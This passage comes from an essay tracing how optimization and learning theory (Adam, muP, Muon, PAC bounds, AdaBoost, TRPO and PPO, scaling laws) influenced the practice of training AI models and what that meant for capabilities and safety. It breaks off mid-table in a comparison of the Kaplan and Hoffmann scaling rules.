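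Practitioners mostly kept using Adam. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) points out that BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used settings with which Adam can fail, according to the 2018 theorem. The paper extends the result to every fixed choice of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, and to AdamW and Muon. It also notes that Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad, despite AMSGrad's better guarantees.

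The details of the counterexample suggest why so few people minded. In the version that Heilman and Mohanty use, the loss has a large slope, just above 2, in every third round. With GPT-3's settings of 0.9 and 0.95, their formulas imply that Adam goes wrong only if that slope is below about 2.003, and the average regret is then under 0.002 per round. Rarer and larger gradients can do more damage, and the 2018 proof for ordinary settings relies on them. Still, a theorem that a method can fail forever on some sequence of losses is weak evidence about one run of fixed length on ordinary text. AMSGrad also had little practical advantage, since preliminary tests in the paper that introduced it found it similar to Adam or somewhat better. Its permanent memory of large gradients may also be a drawback, because one freak gradient can hold down a weight's learning rate for the rest of the run.

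The theory's lasting contribution was the idea of dividing each weight's steps by the root of its squared gradients. The guarantee had almost no effect on which optimizer people used, but the analysis of the failure was of some practical use. Reddi and colleagues explained that a high $\beta_2$ is safer because large gradients then keep affecting the average for longer. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, later found that 0.999 worked better than the customary 0.95 in longer training runs of a small language model.

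### Why the best learning rate drifts with width

The theory behind muP began as an attempt to understand networks whose layers are infinitely wide. These networks are easier to analyse because sums over infinitely many random weights converge to predictable values. In the best-known limit of this kind, the neural tangent kernel, the network's internal features do not change during training. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, called this a fatal weakness in a model of real networks and showed that the standard convention for setting up a network has the same problem. They derived muP to get a limit in which features are learned. In their conclusion, they looked forward to theories of reinforcement learning and generative models but did not mention reducing the compute needed for tuning.

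A tiny network shows what goes wrong. Let it have one input $x$, $n$ hidden units and the output $f = v^\top u\,x$, where $u$ and $v$ are lists of $n$ weights. Under the standard convention, the entries of $u$ start with variance 1 and those of $v$ with variance $1/n$, which keeps the initial output at a reasonable size for any $n$. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 changes $v$ to $v + \theta u$ and $u$ to $u + \theta v$, where the size of $\theta$ does not grow with $n$. The new output is

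$$f = \left[(1+\theta^2)\,v^\top u + \theta\left(\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2\right)\right]x$$

Here $\|u\|^2$ is the sum of the squares of the $n$ entries of $u$. These squares average 1, so the sum is about $n$. The same step therefore changes the output of a network with 8,192 hidden units about 32 times as much as that of a network with 256. A learning rate that works for the narrow network can make the wide one diverge.

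Dividing the learning rate by $n$ stops the jump, but the change in $v$ then moves the output by about $\theta$, while the change in $u$ moves it by only about $\theta/n$. In a very wide network, the first layer therefore hardly learns, which is the problem Yang and Hu wanted to fix.

muP gives each layer its own rule. It initializes the entries of $v$ with variance $1/n^2$, divides the learning rate for $v$ by $n$, and multiplies the learning rate for $u$ by $n$. The terms that come from $\|u\|^2$ and $\|v\|^2$ are then both about $\theta$ at every width. Both layers learn at a pace that no longer depends on $n$, so the best overall learning rate stays the same as the width changes.

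The 2020 work covered plain gradient descent. *Tensor Programs V* worked out the rules for Adam, which are different because Adam already rescales its gradients. For a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the main changes as the width $n$ grows are these:

| Setting | Standard convention | muP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting variance of output weights | proportional to $1/n$ | proportional to $1/n^2$ |
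| Adam learning rate for hidden weights | constant | proportional to $1/n$ |
| Adam learning rate for output weights | constant | proportional to $1/n$ |
| Divisor for attention scores between vectors of length $d$ | $\sqrt{d}$ | $d$ |

All the rules have to change together, because retuning only the learning rate of a wide network under the standard convention leaves the layers out of balance and does not fully close the gap. The theory justifies copying settings across widths, but only experiments support copying them across depths, batch sizes and training lengths. Settings that guard against overfitting, such as weight decay, do not transfer.

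### What muP saved, and who uses it

Tuning a 40-million-weight model to find settings for a 6.7-billion-weight model took 7 percent of the compute used to train the larger model. In a second test, the team tuned a 13-million-weight model and copied the settings to a version of BERT with 350 million weights. The resulting model beat BERT's published results, but the tuning took about as much compute as training the 350-million-weight model once. The percentage was much lower for the larger target because the compute needed for tuning depends on the small model. The method therefore saves the most compute for whoever trains the largest models.

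Both comparisons were with published results from models that may have been poorly tuned. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) took the GPT-3 recipe for a model of about 100 million weights and changed only the learning rate, which made training up to twice as fast. If the learning rates for GPT-3's larger models were also poorly chosen, much of muP's advantage came from the careful tuning it made practical, and another practical way of tuning might have gained as much.

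Developers can find the best settings for several small models, fit a curve to them and extrapolate to larger ones. Wen and colleagues describe this as common practice for large models, citing work by the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used their own fitted curve to predict AdamW settings for a 1.2-billion-weight model, which then reached a loss within 0.003 of what a full search achieved. They call the *Tensor Programs* series pivotal, but it makes less counterfactual difference because this cruder method works well.

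It is hard to tell how many leading developers use muP. Greg Yang and Edward Hu wrote *Tensor Programs V* with eight colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, so OpenAI knew of the method early. It is unclear whether OpenAI used it to train its products, and its GPT-4 report leaves out the training method. The clearest public descendants of the idea are optimizers, such as Muon, that build the width correction into the update itself.

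### Deriving Muon

Most of a language model's weights are arranged in matrices. Adam treats a matrix as a loose collection of numbers, while Muon uses its structure. One can write any matrix $B$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ describe perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which say how much the matrix stretches its input along each direction. In Muon, $B$ is a running average of past gradients. The optimizer sets every singular value to one and takes a step:

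$$B = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,UV^\top$$

If the gradient matrix has singular values 10, 1 and 0.1, gradient descent moves a hundred times as far along the first direction as along the third, while Muon moves equally far along all three.

The theoretical derivation starts from the question of which change $\Delta$ in the weights lowers the loss fastest for its size. Li and Hong (2025), in *A Note on the Convergence of Muon and Further*, state it as the problem of minimising

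$$\mathrm{tr}(B^\top \Delta) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\|\Delta\|^2$$

The first term is the predicted change in the loss and the second is a penalty for large steps. The best step depends on how one measures size. If size is the root of the sum of squares, the best step is gradient descent. If it is the largest entry, every weight moves by the same amount, up or down, which is roughly what Adam does without its averaging. Muon comes from the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. Among all changes with spectral norm $r$, $-r\,UV^\top$ lowers the first term most, by $r$ times the sum of $B$'s singular values. The best $r$ is then $\eta$ times that sum. Muon drops the sum and uses the learning rate to set the step size.

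The spectral norm is a natural choice because it limits how much a change in a layer's weights can alter the layer's output. muP controls much the same thing, which helps explain why Muon's learning rates carry over well between widths.

Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon uses an approximation called Newton–Schulz, which needs only matrix multiplications. One version scales the singular values to lie between 0 and 1, then applies the polynomial $2x - 1.5x^3 + 0.5x^5$ to them five times. A singular value of 0.05 ends up at about 0.96, but one of 0.003 reaches only about 0.1, so the weakest directions still contribute little to Muon's update. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, tracked singular values in models of 77 million to 2.8 billion weights and found that this may matter more as models grow. In most layers the typical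 values shrank slowly with model size, but in some late layers they shrank almost in inverse proportion to it. If the trend continues, a thousandfold increase in size would cut the typical values to about a sixth in most layers and to about a thousandth in those late layers, where developers would then need to apply the polynomial more times.

### Whether the theory came first

Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse published the derivation from the spectral norm in September 2024, and Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon later that year. The theory therefore came first, but by at most a few months, and the people involved were working on closely related problems. Matrix-based optimizers predate both. Shampoo, from 2018, multiplies the gradient by matrices built from past gradients, and its update becomes exactly $UV^\top$ if it uses only the latest gradient. Shampoo approximates a version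 of AdaGrad that Duchi and colleagues defined in 2011 and judged impractical for large problems. The spectral-norm argument was thus probably one of several influences on Muon, and it is hard to say how much later the method would have arrived without it.

Proofs that Muon works came afterwards, as they had for Adam. Li and Hong showed that the average size of the gradient shrinks to zero, but their proof needs either a running average that covers more steps in longer runs or a batch size that grows with the number of steps. Developers do not normally do either in the way the proof requires. Without such conditions, Muon also fails on Heilman and Mohanty's counterexample. When there is only a single weight, Muon can only move it up or down by a fixed amount, so two small gradients in the wrong direction have more effect than one large gradient in the right direction.

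The spectral norm also doesn't explain why Muon is fast. In *Spectral Allocation*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) grant that it accounts for the method's stability and for the transfer of learning rates, but a bound on the size of a step doesn't determine how the loss curves within that bound. To measure this curvature, they split the running average into its singular directions at points along real training runs and found the step along each direction that most reduced the loss on fresh data. The best step was small along the dominant direction and several times larger along most of the others. Muon's equal steps fit this pattern better than those of gradient descent, which are largest along the dominant direction.

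Wu and colleagues then built a variant that keeps Muon's step along the dominant direction and lengthens its steps in the other directions. It needed 13 to 24 percent fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) than Muon to reach the same loss in models of 124 million to 1 billion weights. The explanation led to a change in how to train models, as the learning-rate bound of Schaipp and colleagues had. The change came from measurements, whereas the earlier theory had assumed something simpler.

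### Does Muon halve the cost of training?

In 2025 Liu and colleagues, from the company behind the Kimi models, reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same performance, a compute-equivalent gain of about two. Wen and colleagues suspected that many such claims reflected badly tuned baselines. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. For each optimizer they varied one hyperparameter at a time until no change improved the result, and for the larger models they extrapolated the settings that mattered. They then calculated how much more data AdamW would have needed to match each of the other optimizers' final loss.

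None of AdamW's rivals came close to doubling its speed. Measured in training data, Muon's speedup was about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Muon also does extra work at every step, which a good implementation keeps below 10 percent, so a 1.1 times speedup in data could save almost no time or money. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon's lower loss brought no visible benefit on ten standard tests, where it averaged 67.0 percent against 67.2 for AdamW. Extrapolating from 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

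The ranking of optimizers also depends on training conditions. Muon did best when models trained on 20 to 80 tokens per weight, but two other matrix-based optimizers did better at 160. Semenov and colleagues, who trained 2,900 models, got a different ranking, with AdEMAMix and MARS, both elaborations of AdamW, performing best at 720 million weights. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, because AdEMAMix and MARS work well with the noisy gradients of small batches. Semenov and colleagues also found that Muon improved greatly when they applied weight decay to all the weights, so versions of Muon can differ considerably in quality.

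Developers of much larger models have nevertheless chosen Muon. Magakyan and colleagues list Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as models trained with it, and Wen and colleagues note that Kimi K2 used a modified version. This is a reason to doubt the forecast for 7 billion weights, because companies have a strong incentive to test an optimizer before an expensive training run. It doesn't confirm the factor of two, because developers may have other reasons to choose Muon even if it needs almost as much data as Adam. Muon saves memory by keeping one running average per weight where Adam keeps two, and developers may also value its stability or its predictable learning rates. The gain at the largest scale is probably a factor between 1 and 2, and the controlled tests give no good way to narrow that range.

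The difference matters for timing. Suppose better hardware, bigger budgets and better methods together multiply effective compute by ten each year. The formula for head starts given earlier then implies that a compute-equivalent gain of 2 would bring each later level of capability forward by about three and a half months, and a gain of 1.1 by about two weeks. Both times are upper limits on the counterfactual speed-up, since others might have found Muon or something as good.

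### What safety got out of it

Ngo expects scientific work on optimizers to lead mainly to better optimizers, which fits this record well. The measured benefits of AdaGrad, Adam, muP and Muon are almost all faster or cheaper training. In the margin model, $p_c$ is close to 1 for each of them, so any argument that they helped safety overall has to depend on $s$.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a particular job. Fine-tuning often erodes what the model learned before. Models fine-tuned with Muon kept more of their general ability to follow instructions than those fine-tuned with AdamW, and did equally well at the new job. If Muon also better preserved a model's trained refusal to help with dangerous requests, that would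 be a modest safety benefit, but the study tested whether models obey formatting rules, which doesn't show whether they would keep refusing. The study also covered only four customer datasets at one company.

Cheaper training helps safety researchers, who also train models and often have small budgets, but it helps everyone else too, and muP saves the most on the largest training runs. Safety researchers would gain relative to capabilities teams only if a lack of compute limited their work more. That may be true of some academic groups. It is less plausible for work that depends on access to the most capable models, which cheaper small experiments do not provide.

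A better argument is that muP makes training more predictable. Simon and colleagues hope that a mature theory of learning will provide rigorous foundations for safety work, and muP is among their main examples of progress. When small and large models train in comparable ways, a small model is a more trustworthy stand-in for a large one. A researcher could then test a training method meant to prevent deception on a small model, with less worry that an ill-suited learning rate would spoil the result at full size. So far, though, the evidence for transfer concerns hyperparameters and loss, so a developer can use muP to choose the learning rate for a model a hundred times larger but not to predict whether that model will deceive anyone.

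## Learning bounds and the algorithms built from them

Learning bounds address whether a rule learned from a limited number of examples will also work on new ones, whereas the theory behind Adam, muP and Muon concerns how a network fits its training data. One algorithm from research on learning bounds helped computers find faces in real time, and a separate line of proofs led to the method that trained ChatGPT. The bounds themselves explain very little about large neural networks.

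### Probably approximately correct learning

Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984. A learner sees random examples from a fixed source, labelled by an unknown rule from a known class, and must produce its own rule. The class is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, will with probability at least $1-\delta$ produce a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new examples from the same source. This must hold for every source, every rule in the class and every positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Valiant also required the algorithm to run in a reasonable time.

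The simplest bound applies when the class $H$ is finite and the learner picks any rule that fits all its examples. It then needs no more than

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. The proof is short. A rule with an error above $\varepsilon$ fits $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$, and the formula makes this equal to $\delta$.

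Suppose an email has 20 yes-or-no features, and the rule for spam requires some features, forbids others and ignores the rest. There are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, such rules. Yet 532 emails are enough for 99 percent confidence that the learned rule's error is at most 5 percent, because the number of emails needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules.

### Boosting

PAC learning requires a learner to be able to make its error as small as one likes. In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Valiant asked whether one could always build such a strong learner by combining weak learners, which only have to do slightly better than guessing. A weak learner might, for example, have an error of at most 40 percent on every possible source of examples.

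Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that a learning algorithm only slightly better than guessing can be turned into a highly accurate one. His construction trains rule A on ordinary examples, rule B on a mixture that A gets right exactly half the time, and rule C on examples where A and B disagree. If each has an error of at most $\beta$, their majority vote has an error of at most $3\beta^2 - 2\beta^3$, so an error of 40 percent falls to about 35 percent. Repeating the construction with each vote as a new rule reduces the error to about 3 percent after five levels, using 243 weak rules.

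Schapire and Yoav Freund turned the idea into a practical algorithm, AdaBoost, in 1995. They derived it from a method for limiting regret, the same quantity that the proof behind AdaGrad bounds. AdaBoost gives each training example a weight, and after every round it raises the weights of the examples that the latest rule got wrong. The next rule therefore concentrates on the difficult cases, and the final answer is a vote in which more accurate rules count for more. If the rule in round $t$ has a weighted error of $\frac12 - \gamma_t$, then after $T$ rounds

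$$\text{training error} \;\le\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{1-4\gamma_t^2} \;\le\; \exp\left(-2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t^2\right)$$

If each weak rule is wrong 40 percent of the time, 231 rounds of AdaBoost guarantee a training error below 1 percent. With 10,000 examples, 461 rounds guarantee zero training error, because the bound is then below one mistake in 10,000. AdaBoost was much easier to use than earlier boosting methods, which required users to know in advance how much better than chance the weak rules would be.

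In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones used AdaBoost to find faces in images. Each of their weak rules compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, and AdaBoost picked a few thousand comparisons from more than 180,000 candidates. They arranged these in a cascade, so that quick early stages rejected most of the image and later stages examined only the promising regions. Their detector processed 15 frames per second on an ordinary computer of the time, about 15 times as fast as a well-known earlier detector of similar accuracy. Cameras with face detection went on sale around 2005.

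The uptake lag from Schapire's proof was 11 years to a real-time detector and about 15 to consumer cameras. Only six of the 11 years came after AdaBoost. Viola and Jones clearly built directly on the theory, but how much they depended on it is harder to judge. Much of the detector's speed came from the cascade, which drew little on the theorem. Statisticians were also developing ways to combine many simple models in the 1990s, and they might have reached something similar within a few years without the theory. In 2000, three of them showed that AdaBoost amounts to fitting a familiar kind of statistical model one term at a time. Their version led to gradient-boosted trees, which became a standard choice for data in tables.

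The bound on training error implies nothing by itself about new data. Adding rounds often did no harm, although the usual bounds for new data implied that it eventually would. In one test on letter recognition, AdaBoost made no training errors after five rounds, yet its test error fell from 8.4 percent at that point to 3.1 percent after 1,000 rounds. Practitioners were already using AdaBoost by the time theorists offered an explanation based on how decisive the votes were.

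### From a policy-improvement bound to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For a chatbot, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. Changing the policy also changes which states it reaches, so an update that looks good on past data can make the policy worse.

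Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved how cautious an update has to be. They mixed the old policy with a proposed better one, $\pi'$, giving $\pi'$ a weight of $\alpha$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\pi'$$

An action's advantage is how much more reward it brings than the old policy's average from the same state. In a slightly simplified form, the result is

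$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{2\gamma a}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the expected total reward, $L$ is a forecast of it that assumes the new policy will visit the same states as the old one, and $a$ is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, of $\pi'$ in any state. The discount $\gamma$, just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The forecast gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the penalty to $\alpha^2$, so a small enough step towards a better $\pi'$ must increase $\eta$. The method also needed a supply of good proposals for $\pi'$ and the ability to restart the learner in states the researchers chose.

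Mixtures of policies are awkward to use with neural networks, so *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the bound to any pair of policies. The paper kept the forecast and the penalty, but redefined $\alpha$ as the largest share of probability that the update moves between actions in any state, redefined $a$ as the largest advantage of any single action, and changed the constant from 2 to 4. This bound allows only tiny steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it can't guarantee any improvement once an update moves more than about 0.5 percent of the probability in some state.

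Their practical algorithm, TRPO, therefore lacks the guarantee. It replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on how far each update may move the policy, measured that movement as an average over states instead of at the worst state, and estimated everything from samples. TRPO still tended to improve steadily as it learned to control simulated robots and play Atari games. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later restored part of the theory by bounding how much worse such an update could make the policy.

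TRPO was complicated and didn't work with some common network designs. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, kept the forecast but dropped the explicit limit. Their method, PPO, computes the ratio $r_t$ between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one, and maximises the average of

$$\begin{cases}\hat A_t \cdot \min(r_t,\,1+\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat A_t \ge 0\\[2pt] \hat A_t \cdot \max(r_t,\,1-\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat A_t < 0\end{cases}$$

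where $\hat A_t$ is the action's estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. If an action turned out well, PPO gains nothing from making it more than 1.2 times as likely as before. This clipping of the ratio removes the incentive for large changes without forbidding them. The clipped formula is a cautious version of the forecast, but as *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out, it is not in general a lower bound on the true reward, so nothing remains of the original guarantee.

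Clipping worked better than a penalty like the one in the original bound. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with clipping averaged 0.82, while versions with a penalty reached at most 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, so controlling the step size mattered a great deal, even though the proved formula for doing so was unnecessary.

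In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how they used PPO to train InstructGPT, a project of OpenAI's alignment team. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people, trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and then used PPO to train the fine-tuned model to produce answers that the second model scored higher. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that called for using only a supplied text. OpenAI (2022) described the same procedure, including PPO, in its launch post for ChatGPT.

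The path from theorem to chatbot took 20 years and is unusually well documented. Each paper cites the one before, and John Schulman worked on TRPO, PPO, InstructGPT and ChatGPT. But the comparison with GPT-3 measures the effect of the whole procedure, including the human-written answers, not PPO alone. In 2024, Arash Ahmadian and colleagues found that simpler methods based on REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, did at least as well as PPO at learning from human feedback. OpenAI could perhaps have trained a similar chatbot without the bound, although that is easier to see in hindsight. The theorem may therefore have sped up RLHF only slightly, whether or not RLHF was good on balance.

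### What has changed since PPO

PPO normally trains a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward to expect from each state. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the original experiments, and scores each one against the group's average:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is now the reward for answer $i$. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping. DeepSeek used it for its larger models too, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, and after the success of the company's reasoning model R1 most open-source developers gave up critics. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared the two approaches in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better with small batches, while GRPO usually caught up or overtook it with larger ones.

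Other developers moved further from PPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, learns from human comparisons without this kind of reinforcement learning, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a separate line of work. The Kimi k1.5 and k2.5 models used online policy mirror descent, according to *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026). PPO's clipping nevertheless remained the standard for language models in early 2026, according to *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which counts GRPO as a variant of PPO.

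Qi and colleagues argue that clipping is poorly suited to language models because their vocabularies contain so many rare tokens. If an update raises a token's probability from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, the ratio of new to old probability is 100 and PPO clips it, although less than 1 percent of the total probability has moved. If a token falls from 99 percent to 80 percent, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO leaves it alone, although 19 percent has moved. The original bound limited how much probability moved. Their method goes back to limiting that quantity, and it trained more stably and efficiently than GRPO.

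They also had to prove a new bound, because the old one becomes infinite when later rewards count in full, as they do for language models. The new penalty grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, it exceeds the largest possible change in reward once an update moves more than about 0.1 percent of the probability at any position, so developers still have to choose step sizes by experiment. But they can use the bound to decide what to limit. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that an early token affects everything written after it, so the same change weakens the bound more near the start of an answer. Building on the line of proof that Kakade and Langford used more than twenty years earlier, they set tighter limits on early tokens and got the best average scores on competition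 mathematics among the methods they tested.

### *Perceptrons* and the turn away from neural networks

A theorem can also discourage work, and the usual example is *Perceptrons*, which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published in 1969. A perceptron is an early kind of neural network that looks at an image $X$ made of black and white points. It computes simple features $\phi(X)$, each of which may depend on only some of the points, and answers yes if

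$$\sum_\phi w_\phi\,\phi(X) > \theta$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_\phi$ but not the features. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of black points in an image is odd only if at least one feature depends on every point. On a 20 by 20 grid, that means all 400 points, so the perceptron cannot compute the answer from local features alone.

Parity depends only on how many points are black, so if a perceptron can compute it, averaging that perceptron's weights over all rearrangements of the points gives another perceptron that computes it. If each feature depends on at most $k$ points, the new perceptron's weighted sum is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the number of black points. Parity changes with each additional black point, so on an image of $n$ points the polynomial must cross the threshold $n$ times. A polynomial of degree $k$ can cross it at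 most $k$ times, so $k$ must be at least $n$.

The theorem does not cover networks that learn their own features in intermediate layers, and such networks can compute parity without any single feature that solves the whole problem. Minsky and Papert guessed that extending perceptrons to more layers would be fruitless, but they did not prove it. The practical obstacle was training the intermediate layers, which nobody had a good way to do. Backpropagation, which computes the gradient for every layer, became popular only in 1986.

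The historian Mikel Olazaran, drawing partly on interviews with people involved, found in 1996 that the familiar account of the book killing neural network research for over a decade was too simple. Researchers already knew that single-layer networks had serious limits. Several groups had left the field or changed direction before 1969, and funding was moving towards AI based on symbols and explicit rules. Neural network research also continued on a smaller scale. Olazaran argued that much of the book's influence came from the growing symbolic camp treating its results about simple perceptrons as a verdict on neural networks in general.

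The dates support Olazaran's account, though not completely, because Minsky and Papert had been circulating their criticisms for years before the book appeared. In 1974 Paul Werbos described how to train multilayer networks with backpropagation, but few researchers were interested, which suggests that discouragement held back research in addition to the lack of a training method. The theorem probably strengthened a shift that funding and technical difficulties had already begun. It probably affected modern AI even less, because networks on today's scale required much faster computers and far more data than were available then.

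### Networks that memorise random labels

According to classical learning theory, learning works because a learner that can choose only among fairly simple rules is unlikely to fit its data by luck. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether this could explain the success of neural networks. They replaced the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with random ones, so that a network could fit them only by memorising them.

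The networks memorised the random labels with the same settings as before and only moderately longer training. One with about 1.65 million weights fitted every training label but scored 9.78 percent on new images, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted every one but scored 85.75 percent on new images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2 percent of the random labels. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise. Standard techniques against overfitting improved results on real data somewhat, but most networks could still memorise random labels even with them.

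These results are a serious problem for bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best rule in a class can match random labels. For $n$ examples $x_i$ and coin flips $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, it is

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\max_{h \in H}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

For yes-or-no questions, the error on new data is at most the training error plus the complexity of the class plus a small correction. If the class can match any labels, its complexity is 1, and the bound guarantees only that the error will be at most 100 percent. Theorists call such a bound vacuous.

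The simple PAC bound is no more useful. If each weight takes 32 bits, the network with 1.65 million weights has about $2^{53{,}000{,}000}$ possible states. The bound then requires about 366 million examples to guarantee an error of at most 10 percent, which is more than 7,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 provides.

Studying the training algorithm instead of the class of rules doesn't help either. Uniform stability, one such approach, measures how much a trained model can change when one example changes, whatever the labels are. The network, the images and the training method were the same for true and random labels, so any bound that ignores the labels has to allow for the gap of about 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy that random labels produce. It therefore can't explain why the gap was only 14 points with true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) rejects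 the reply that training can reach only a small and simple part of what a network could represent, because training did reach the solutions that fit random labels.

The experiment also shows how learning bounds differ from optimization theory. Training drives the loss to zero even on random labels, so *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that a proof that training converges may give no information about how well a model does on new data.

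Some later bounds were not vacuous. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proved that a network sorting handwritten digits into two groups had an error of at most about 16 percent, when its measured error was about 3 percent. They did this by making the bound depend on the particular network that training had found. Others have since obtained meaningful bounds for language models. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to worst-case guarantees, but it remains open whether a theory that aims for such predictions can succeed where classical bounds failed.

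This work had little effect on how developers built networks. They kept making networks larger even though classical bounds gave no reason to expect good results, and they could check the results better by testing on new examples. With 10,000 test examples not used in training, the measured error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate, with 95 percent confidence. This is also a learning bound, but it applies to a single finished model, so it doesn't depend on the size of the class of rules.

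Tighter bounds would probably not have helped safety much either. A PAC guarantee limits how often a model is wrong on examples like those it trained on. A model could meet it and still fail in the rare or unfamiliar situations where a mistake would do the most harm.

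## Scaling laws as forecasts and as instructions

Classical learning bounds gave developers no reason to expect larger networks to perform better, but scaling laws did, and they predicted by how much. Because they are curves fitted to data, they can fail outside the measured range, as the first influential one did. Even so, they have probably affected what AI companies build more than any theorem about learning has. A developer can use a scaling law as a forecast of how well a model will perform for a given budget, or as an instruction for how to spend that budget.

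### How to split a compute budget

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the loss of a language model with $N$ weights, trained on $D$ tokens, by the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the last is the penalty for finite data. Training takes about $C = 6ND$ operations, because each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight to compute the model's output, and about four more operations per weight to compute the gradient.

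With a fixed budget $C$, a larger model means less data, since $D = C/(6N)$. Substituting this into the formula, differentiating with respect to $N$ and setting the result to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the best split, then, making the model 1 percent larger would lower the loss exactly as much as adding 1 percent more data. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

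$$N^* = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D^* = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the model and the data should both grow as the square root of compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, and estimated the exponent for $N^*$ in three ways. Fixing the compute and varying the model size to find the lowest loss gave 0.49, reading the best size off whole training curves gave 0.50, and fitting the formula above gave 0.46. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later redid the fit of the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They found $\alpha$ to be about 0.35 and $\beta$ about 0.37, which puts the exponent at 0.51, in line with the first two estimates.

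Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had reached a different answer two years earlier at OpenAI. They found that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$, which leaves only $C^{0.27}$ for data, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". The two rules diverge quickly as budgets grow:

| Increase in compute | Kaplan: model | Kaplan: data | Hoffmann: model | Hoffmann: data |
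|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

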